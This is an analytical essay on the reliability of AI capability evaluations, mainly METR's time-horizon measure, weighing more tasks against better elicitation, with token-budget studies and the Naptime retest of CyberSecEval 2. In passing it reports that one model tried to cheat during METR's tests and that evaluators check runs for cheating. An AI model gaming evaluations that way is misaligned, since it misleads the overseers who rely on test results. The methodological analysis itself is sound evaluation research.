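METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. When a researcher estimates the length instead, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest listed lengths are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. A model that solves a "16-hour" task may have done only 8 hours' worth of work, in which case its estimated horizon is too high.

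Adding tasks with equally noisy length estimates would not reduce the bias, so the confidence interval would narrow around a time horizon that is still too high, as in Meng's big data paradox.

More human attempts at the existing tasks would reduce the noise in the task lengths. On METR's figures, replacing a researcher's estimate with the time from one successful human attempt reduces the variance of the logarithm of the length by about 45%, and using the average of four such times reduces it by about 86%. METR has only an estimate for 26 tasks of eight hours or more, so the measurements could improve considerably without any new tasks.

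How much this would change the results is unclear. METR tried adding further noise in stages, measuring how the horizon responded, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. But adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, so METR's range for the correction is wide.

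Even the direction of the net error is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with code written almost entirely by AI, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error in those times would matter more. If it were as large as the typical spread between people, it would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is plausible because METR's contractors know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day, and averaging over more contractors would not remove it.

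### Choosing tasks for a finer scale

Even with perfect human times, a suite could have many tasks and still have a coarse scale. The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from 26 models' results. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

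Tasks of 5, 10 and 20 minutes would be about equally hard for the models, so adding them would not make the scale much finer. It would be better to space tasks by how often existing models solve them. NIST's finding that question writers' difficulty labels were a weak guide on GPQA-Diamond supports this approach. Nguyen and Fithian's revised curve also predicted success on held-out data better than METR's, so evaluators can get some improvement from METR's data without adding tasks.

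Partial credit would also make the scale finer, since METR's scoring programs give the same score to a model that gets most of the way through a 20-hour task and one that makes no progress. But it would change what the horizon means, because the curve describes the chance of finishing a task. Someone would also have to decide how much credit an unfinished task should get. Partial credit would make no difference at the top of the scale, since a model that already passes gets full marks under either rule.

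### What longer tasks cost

METR mainly reports how much time its evaluations take. Testing one model requires about 1,000 runs, which should take a day but usually take at least one to two weeks because the testing software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Timing humans on the tasks adds more work. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically has about four people attempt each task. The people METR hires have about five years' relevant experience on average.

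By a rough calculation, METR would need about four times as many long tasks, or 93 more, to halve the width of its interval on a logarithmic scale, from a factor of 2 either way to a factor of about 1.4. If four people attempted each new task and each attempt took 12 hours, the attempts would take almost 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, they would cost about $450,000, or about $1.5 million if each attempt took 40 hours. Neither figure includes writing and checking the tasks, or extra attempts to replace those in which the human fails.

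The tasks might not stay useful for long either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. At that rate, raising the longest task from 30 hours to 120 would extend the suite's useful life by about eight months. But METR can use the same tasks for every model it tests in those months, and several developers and regulators may rely on the results, so the suite's value is the sum of its value to all the decisions it informs.

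### When the suite is saturated

A suite is saturated when its tasks are too easy to separate the strongest models. At that point, the best argument supporters of new tasks have is that the old ones can no longer inform decisions about the newest models. If a model solves almost every task, the evaluator learns that its capability is high but not how high. A regulator whose threshold lies above the level the suite can measure would do the same thing whatever the exact score.

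Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can do a week's work (40 hours), and one model has a horizon of 20 hours and another 80. If we use the flat curve fitted to Opus 4.6 and treat all 31 long tasks as 12-hour tasks, the first model should solve about 18 and the second about 23 or 24. The margin of error on either count is about five tasks, even if the tasks are independent, so the test could easily miss a fourfold difference in horizon.

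Harder tasks are the only way to measure capability above the ceiling, which makes this argument stronger than a general complaint about wide intervals. Better elicitation would raise the score of a model already near the top, leaving even fewer unsolved tasks to distinguish it from its competitors.

METR had reached this point by early 2026, when its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated". In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. In June, METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite but found that the result depended heavily on how it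 treated the model's attempts to cheat. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget.

METR updated its chart in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence from METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This result is informative about current models, but a test that every model fails, like one that every model passes, cannot distinguish between them. A finer score that separated nearly useful designs from hopeless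 ones would show progress before any model succeeded.

### The single-protocol reply

Extra tasks may not close the elicitation gap, because METR would still run them under one protocol for each model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes on its page about the measure, *METR Time Horizons*, that METR tested most of the models with the same in-house scaffold. If that scaffold holds a model back, it probably does so on the new tasks too.

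METR partly addresses this criticism. It tries out the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks and fixes obvious faults before running the main test, and it checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. But these checks reduce the elicitation gap by an unknown amount, and the interval doesn't include the remaining uncertainty. Longer tasks may increase that uncertainty. A 40-hour task produces a longer history than a 4-hour one, so the result depends more on what the scaffold keeps, and a token budget that was large enough for short tasks may run out.

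The earlier threshold model lets us compare the two problems while the suite is not saturated. In that model, quadrupling the number of tasks was worth more than halving the elicitation uncertainty, τ, whenever τ was smaller than the standard error. An interval that extends a factor of 2 either way corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. So if elicitation typically makes METR's estimates wrong by less than a factor of 1.4, quadrupling the tasks would be the better improvement for the same money; above that, halving τ would be better.

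## The case for spending on elicitation first

Critics of current practice believe that elicitation errors are often much larger than sampling errors. If they are right, adding tasks under a weak elicitation protocol only gives a more precise underestimate of what the model can do.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, makes this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies cite results from tests for dangerous capabilities to support their claims that their models are safe, but he objects that they rarely explain why the results indicate safety. He also thinks their tests bring out too little of what the models can do, for example because the companies withhold tools or count a wrongly formatted answer as a failure when a real user would fix it. He admits that he cherry-picked his examples, because the companies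 publish too little for a systematic analysis.

### Two cases from 2024 and 2025

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.24 on four of METR's RE-Bench research tasks. A score of 0 matches the solution the model is given at the start, and 1 matches an expert's solution. Stein-Perlman compares this with two results for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Anthropic got 0.21 from that model, and he writes that METR had got 0.51 on the same tasks. The newer model scored only 0.03 higher than the older one under Anthropic's protocol, while the older model scored 0.30 higher in METR's test than in Anthropic's.

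The 0.30 may not all be due to elicitation. Anthropic used a modified version of the tasks and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences". Stein-Perlman suspects weaker elicitation, but says in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that METR's way of reporting results seems complicated and that he hasn't investigated it. He also points out that Anthropic ran one task only four times, even though scores varied a lot between runs, so chance may have contributed.

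It is also unclear whether a score of 0.51 would have changed Anthropic's conclusion, because the company set no pass mark for RE-Bench. It did set one, a 20% success rate, for a task in which the model removes near-duplicate entries from a file. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 runs, two short of the mark. Slightly better prompting might have produced two more successes, but so might chance. The 95% interval for the success rate goes from about 1% to 25%, and Anthropic could have narrowed it just by running the task more often.

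Stein-Perlman's other main example is clearer. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests involve a buffer overflow, a bug that lets an overlong input overwrite neighbouring memory. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with only an input that would exploit the bug. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or fix an input that almost worked. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05, and Meta concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

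Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the tests with a scaffold called Naptime. It gave the model room to reason, a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps, and it checked automatically whether an attack had worked. The table shows the scores on the buffer overflow tests. Where the model had 20 attempts, the score is from its best one.

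| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 1.00 with ten attempts, which is the rise from 5% to 100% that Stein-Perlman cites. He treats it as refuting Meta's claims about its own models, but Glazunov and Brand tested no Meta models.

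With one attempt under Meta's prompt, all four models scored between 0.00 and 0.02. Testing them on a thousand more programs of the same kind would have confirmed those scores without revealing that two of the models could exploit most of the programs when given tools and several attempts. Extra attempts under Meta's prompt would not have revealed this either, since every point the models gained that way was half credit for a partial solution. Smaller faults also lowered scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

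Better elicitation can also expose faults in the test. On CyberSecEval 2's harder memory-corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. But Glazunov and Brand noticed that a badly formed input was enough to crash some of the programs. When they removed this shortcut, the score fell to 0.55.

Meta's conclusion may still have been correct. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work, and Stein-Perlman agrees that the model wasn't dangerous. But the retest undermined Meta's evidence, because even a model that could exploit every program would have scored about as low under Meta's prompt.

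Both cases are now dated. AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a Stanford page based on METR's run logs, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.97, but this is an average of pass-or-fail results, so it isn't comparable with 0.24 or 0.51. Outsiders have also begun to check companies' reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but METR notes that the risk report relies substantially on evidence that isn't public, including results from Anthropic's internal AI research tests.

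### How much a larger token budget adds

Two hand-picked cases can't show how large elicitation errors usually are. UK AISI cites research that found elicitation techniques to be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but an evaluator can't tell from this how far off a particular score might be. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al.), published by UK AISI researchers in June 2026, measures part of the error directly. It records how models' scores changed when they had far larger token budgets than usual.

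The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The researchers tested them on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which consists of practical tasks on a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software engineering tasks
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning
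- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions from many fields

The study also includes existing UK AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In total, the study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark has results for all 12 models.

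Each run in the main experiment had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the cybersecurity runs had up to 50 or 100 million. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended if a second model judged several answers in a row to be equivalent.

In the main experiment, each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs it received feedback after every submission on whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The cybersecurity results come from five runs per task, all with feedback on correctness.

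The next table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the study's limit. Where published budgets vary, the usual budget is the largest published one. The ± figures are standard deviations across the six models and two feedback conditions. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
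|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Repeated submission raised the share of solved tasks on every benchmark. Compared with the first answer in each run, the gain was 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. These gains overlap with those in the table because a model with more tokens can also submit more answers, so adding the two sets of figures would count some gains twice.

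Three answers were enough to get 90% of the gain from resubmission on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. An evaluator who allows three answers instead of one would get most of the gain on some benchmarks at little cost.

### Reporting a curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets. To draw the curve, an evaluator notes how many tokens each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. The score at budget t is then

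score(t) = runs that had succeeded by t tokens / all runs

One set of runs at the largest budget gives the whole curve of performance against budget, so evaluators don't need to repeat the test at each smaller budget. This assumes the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget.

A curve also makes it less important to agree on who the relevant user is. A regulator can read the score at a small budget for a poorly funded attacker and at the largest budget for a government agency. Readers often can't tell where on the curve a single published score falls. The study lists 61 sources that report results on its five main benchmarks, and 42 of them don't state a token limit.

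The researchers measure how fast a curve is still rising at the limit by comparing the score there with the score at half the budget:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model solves 46% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 48% with 10 million, the evaluator's limit. The slope is 2/log₁₀ 2, or about 6.6. A regulator who restricts any model that can solve half the tasks would clear this one. But if the curve continues at the same rate, the model will reach 50% with 20 million tokens. The 48% is only a lower bound, so clearing the model assumes that nobody dangerous will double the budget.

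The regulator shouldn't treat the 50% as a measurement either, because curves tend to flatten and nobody has tested this one beyond 10 million tokens. If the curve had been flat from 5 million onwards, the regulator would have better grounds for clearing the model, although a different scaffold might still raise the score.

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still rising if its slope is at least 1 point. By this rule, all six models were still improving at the limit on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag puzzles and three of five on The Last Ones. The results for FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget.

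The mixed results depend on very few runs. Each FrontierMath curve comes from five runs on each of 12 tasks, so a single run that first succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the final score and makes the slope 5.5. Even with 100 tasks, two such runs out of 500 are enough to push the slope past the 1-point mark. Chance losses can't cancel out these gains, because a curve of this kind never goes down. So an evaluator who wants to know whether a curve has levelled off needs many tasks and runs as well as a large budget, and the case for more tasks applies to the elicitation study too.

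### Why fixed budgets can understate newer models more

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger token budgets. An evaluator who tested them all at a small budget would have missed part of the difference between them. Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's usual budget from 100,000 tokens to 1 million in 2025, so comparing scores from before and after that change would attribute to the newer models some improvement that came from the larger budget.

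McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks on six of the benchmarks to find out what newer models do better. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, which rules out a single lucky success. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens to solve them on only four. So the progress came mainly from solving more and harder tasks, and a small budget can cut a model off before it finishes a hard one.

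But newer models don't gain more from every kind of elicitation. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, they tended to gain less from repeated submission because they were more often right the first time. They also tended to gain less on all five main benchmarks when the researchers split the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On FrontierMath, the split lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A tight token budget may therefore understate the capabilities of newer models more, while allowing only a single answer may understate those of older models more. These trends are rough because they come from just six models.

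### Benchmarks where the budget made little difference

Scores rose by 1.3 points or less on three of the five benchmarks in the main experiment. This seems to count against spending on elicitation first, but the three results have different explanations.

TerminalBench's usual limit was already close to the study's, so the 1.3-point gain came from raising the limit by only about 40%. Relative to that increase, the score rose almost as fast as on FrontierMath. The baseline was also generous, because McFadyen and colleagues used the token equivalent of TerminalBench's longest time limit. The limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, so an evaluator who keeps to each task's own limit would cut off most tasks much earlier.

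On SWE-Bench Pro, an extra 14 million tokens per run raised the score by 0.3 points. This suggests that evaluators who already use the top of the usual range have little to gain from larger token budgets, at least with this scaffold. However, the published range begins at about 473,000 tokens, and the 0.3-point figure doesn't include any gain between there and 16 million.

HealthBench is the best counterexample, because the score hardly moved when the token budget grew more than 600-fold. But when the researchers instead divided the 10 million tokens among ten runs, the share of tasks solved by at least one run rose from 50% to 78%. They counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median for all runs, so a user would need some way to recognise the best of the ten answers to get the same benefit.

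The spread of the gains helps an evaluator decide whether to spend on more tasks or better elicitation. Suppose the evaluator tests a model at the usual budget and adds the average gain from the study to the score. This correction will typically be wrong by about the standard deviation of the gains, so the standard deviation is a rough estimate of the elicitation uncertainty, τ. The evaluator can then apply the earlier rule by comparing τ with the standard error.

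With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error is at most 5 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, τ would be about 10, so the evaluator should improve the elicitation first. On SWE-Bench Pro, τ would be 0.3, so adding tasks would be better. These estimates cover only the token budget and the resubmissions it allows. The full elicitation uncertainty is presumably larger, because it also includes uncertainty from the scaffold and the prompt.

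FrontierMath is harder to judge because the study used only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points equals about one and a half problems. With one run per problem, the standard error of a FrontierMath score could be as high as 14 points, more than the estimated τ of 11. By the same rule, an evaluator with so few problems should add more before working on elicitation. The problems are also public, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of them, which could explain part of the difference between old and new models.

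### Feedback that real users may not have

A model that learns whether each answer is correct can keep trying until it succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Someone who already knew the answers would have no reason to ask the model, so the figures with feedback probably overstate what most users could get.

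Even without feedback, the scoring is generous, because a run counts as successful if any of its answers was correct. A model that gives 12 different answers to an obscure question gets full credit for one correct guess, but a user would have to choose one of the 12. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in these runs, the share of tasks solved fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A small pilot suggested that another model could pick out the right answer often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

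The objection is weaker where users can check results themselves. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker knows immediately whether an exploit worked, so feedback on correctness is realistic for the capture-the-flag puzzles. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting only the first or last answer didn't lower the results. On FrontierMath, the larger budget added almost as much without feedback (11.4 points) as with it (11.9 points), but a good part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depends on feedback.

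According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow multiple attempts. He considers allowing multiple attempts more realistic, because users can often try again or easily pick the best of several results. That is true for someone trying to make a program run faster, who can time each version, but less so for someone seeking medical advice or a plan for a laboratory procedure, who may not find out which answer was best until much later.

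### What a curve costs

For Humanity's Last Exam, the study's limit of 5 million tokens per run is 78 times the usual budget. Running each question five times instead of once could bring token use up to 390 times the usual amount. The actual multiple would be much lower because most runs stop early. Fewer than 5% reached the limit, and most unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Agent benchmarks can use more tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used their whole budget of 10 million tokens.

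Much elicitation work may also have to be repeated for each new model, since current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, according to UK AISI. Tasks, by contrast, can be reused until they become too easy. Elicitation results can also become outdated for the same model if someone discovers a better way to use it. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, asked which of these discoveries should lead evaluators to retest a model, and how quickly the returns to elicitation work diminish. McFadyen and colleagues have begun to answer the second question for token budgets, but not for the skilled labour that goes into prompts and scaffolds.

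In a comment on his own article, Stein-Perlman writes that he doesn't expect evaluation results to have much effect on companies' decisions about safeguards, training or release, and that he doesn't really see them helping governments either. If no result would change what a company does, neither better elicitation nor more precise scores would improve its decisions.

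## The case that coarse measurement is enough for trends and comparisons

Rough scores may be good enough for tracking trends and comparing models. A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI is improving needs the change in scores over time, and a buyer choosing between two models needs the difference between their scores. An error that shifts every score by the same amount changes neither.

Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's time-horizon paper, defends its results on similar grounds in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note METR published in January 2026. Kwa considered the most important numbers to be the slope of the long-run trend (one doubling every six to seven months) and the date when that trend reaches a horizon of one month's work, around 2030. The exact horizon of any one model mattered less to him. Because building tasks and timing people on them was so expensive, the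 team did the least work that would make the main result robust. Even so, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

Kwa also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. On the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, a 20% longer horizon would raise the success rate on 12-hour tasks only from 50% to about 53%. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate the longest horizon grows by 20% in about five weeks.

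### Why a slope tolerates errors in its points

Suppose two models came out a time T apart, and the true horizon doubled N times between them. If METR measured a fraction m₁ of the first model's true horizon and m₂ of the second's, the measured doubling time is

T / (N + log₂(m₂/m₁))

If the two fractions are equal, the logarithm is zero and the error disappears. In an invented example, the true horizon doubles every six months, so over five years it grows from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. The table shows how the estimated doubling time changes when the evaluator understates one or both horizons by half.

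| Understated by half | Measured doubling time over five years | Measured doubling time over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 6.0 months | 6 months |
| Both models | 6.0 months | 6 months |
| Only the later model | 6.7 months | 12 months |
| Only the earlier model | 5.5 months | 4 months |

If a measured capability doubles every six months, it doubles ten times in five years, and a measurement error that changes by a factor of 2 over that period shifts the count by one doubling. The same change in error over one year is one doubling out of two, which ruins the estimate.

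Random errors behave similarly. If each horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of s doublings, the standard error of a fitted slope is

s / √(sum of (dᵢ − d̄)²)

where dᵢ is the release date of model i and d̄ is the average date. Take 11 models released six months apart, each with an interval of a factor of 2 either way, so that s is about half a doubling. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 5.5 to 6.6 months. If the same 11 models had all come out within a year, it would run from about 4 to 11 months.

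METR's errors are correlated across models, which helps the estimate of the slope. Kwa and colleagues explain that a suite whose tasks happen to be easy for their length raises every model's horizon together, which is why the researchers are more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval from 166 to 240, or about 19% either way.

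They also argue that the forecast would still hold if every horizon were off by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that error would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by a little under two years, which matters little to someone asking whether AI will do month-long projects within a decade.

Some evidence suggests that differences between kinds of task also act like a constant factor. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", which covers features of real work such as limited resources and changing conditions. Models did worse on the messier tasks than task length would predict, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the set. The trend for 80% success has a doubling time of 204 days, even though its horizons are four to six times shorter than those for 50% success. It is weaker evidence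 because METR calculates both sets of horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

### Errors that change over time

A measured trend is reliable only if the error stays about the same from one model to the next. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. They suspect the difference comes from the benchmark's time estimates, which were too short by METR's standards, especially for the easiest tasks. That would lower the measured horizons of weaker models and make progress look faster.

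METR's own suite may have a problem of this kind. According to METR (2026), the rough correction for noisy task lengths that cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. The correction would lengthen the doubling time from GPT-2 (2019), which had a horizon of 2 seconds, to Opus 4.6 (2026) only from about 5.8 months to 6.1. It would lengthen the doubling time from o3 (April 2025) to Opus 4.6 from about 3.8 months to 5.

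A change in the task suite gives a more direct test. When METR (2026) moved to version 1.1, some models' estimates changed by more than half, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The test was not very demanding, because METR used the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both trends instead of retesting them. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89.

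The early points matter more than Kwa suggests. Kwa writes that it makes no real difference whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds, because the slope is "pretty similar". On a straight line from GPT-2 to o3, the doubling time is about 5.4 months in the first case and 6.7 in the second. A regression on all the models would change less, and a forecaster working in years could accept either figure, but the difference of about 1.3 months is larger than the interval in the invented example.

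The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length should not change the long-run doubling time much. Kwa is more cautious about recent acceleration. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if researchers systematically misjudged the length of long tasks that have no human completion times, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025. A growing elicitation gap would bias the recent slope downward, and the token-budget results for FrontierMath suggest that this can happen.

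### When errors cancel between two models

A comparison between two models has the same structure as a trend with two points. As in the earlier threshold model, each corrected score has an elicitation error with standard deviation τ and a sampling error with variance σ²/n. Let ρ be the correlation between the elicitation errors of models A and B. The variance of the difference between the two elicitation errors is

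τ² + τ² − 2ρτ² = 2τ²(1 − ρ)

If the sampling errors are independent, their variances add up to 2σ²/n, so

variance of the difference = 2τ²(1 − ρ) + 2σ²/n

When ρ is 1, the elicitation errors cancel completely. When ρ is 0, comparing the models doubles the variance instead of removing it.

The next table uses the same invented values as before, with τ at 12 points and σ at 50. It also gives the chance that a model that is truly 10 points better than another gets the higher corrected score.

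| Evaluation | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.9 | Correct ranking, ρ = 0.9 | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.2 | Correct ranking, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, τ = 12 | 8.9 | 87% | 16.7 | 72% |
| 400 tasks, τ = 12 | 6.4 | 94% | 15.6 | 74% |
| 100 tasks, τ = 6 | 7.6 | 91% | 10.4 | 83% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the 300 extra tasks cut the buyer's chance of choosing the worse model from 13% to 6%. At 0.2, they hardly help, and the buyer should work on elicitation instead. The dividing line is the correlation ρ at which τ²(1 − ρ) equals σ²/n, about 0.83 here.

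So the formula supports only part of the case for coarse measurement. A high correlation makes a rough evaluation more useful for comparisons, but it also means that most of the remaining error is sampling error, which is when extra tasks help most. Whether they are worth adding depends on how much the buyer would lose by choosing a slightly worse model.

Running both models on the same tasks reduces the sampling error without adding tasks. If r is the correlation between their results on each task, the sampling term shrinks to 2σ²(1 − r)/n. Kwa and colleagues at METR found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' success rates. With r at 0.73 and ρ at 0.9, the standard deviation for 100 tasks falls from 8.9 to 6.5 points, about as much as it did with the 300 extra tasks. After that, halving τ would help more than quadrupling the number of tasks, even though ρ is high. But r would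 probably be lower in a typical comparison, because the 0.73 figure comes from repeated runs on tasks that range in length from seconds to many hours, and all models do better on the shortest ones.

The same reasoning shows how many more tasks METR would need to detect the small gaps that Kwa dismisses. With Miller's usual settings, reliably detecting a 20% difference in horizon would take about 57 times as many tasks if the errors in the two horizons were independent, and about 15 times as many if the errors had a correlation of 0.73.

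An evaluator cannot determine ρ from a pair of scores. Two models from the same developer, tested with the same scaffold, may well have similar elicitation errors, while a scaffold designed around one developer's models may lower the scores of another's. A later section covers the evidence on this. The formula also assumes that the evaluator has corrected for differences in the expected gaps. If a small token budget lowers a newer model's score by 15 points and an older one's by 5, the uncorrected comparison is off by 10 points however high the correlation is.

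### Which curve the trend follows

Forecasters need more than a slope, because they have to assume how the trend will continue. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. Moss fitted four growth curves that matched the existing data about equally well but gave different forecasts, shown here as average dates.

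| Growth curve | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

In the comments, someone from METR objected that Moss had left out the models from before 2023, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none fitted a kink in the trend well. Moss's intervals are also too narrow, because Moss treated the human times as exact.

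This is a serious limit on the coarse view, but it does not change the measured slope. Using an exponential curve, Moss gets a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure for recent models. The disagreement is about whether the slope is changing. To answer that, a forecaster has to compare slopes over shorter periods, where errors matter more. Kwa concedes the point for long-range forecasts. In one model of AI timelines, changing the assumption about how far growth departs from an exponential can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

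Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth may already be slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that it was steepest on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. However, they measured error in minutes, so the few models with the longest time horizons dominate the result, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. They acknowledge that the two error figures aren't directly comparable.

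Results from later models are evidence against this curve. An S-shaped curve of this type levels off at twice the height of its steepest point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, which puts the ceiling at roughly 4 hours. METR has since estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lowest of its noise-adjusted estimates for that model is just over 5 hours.

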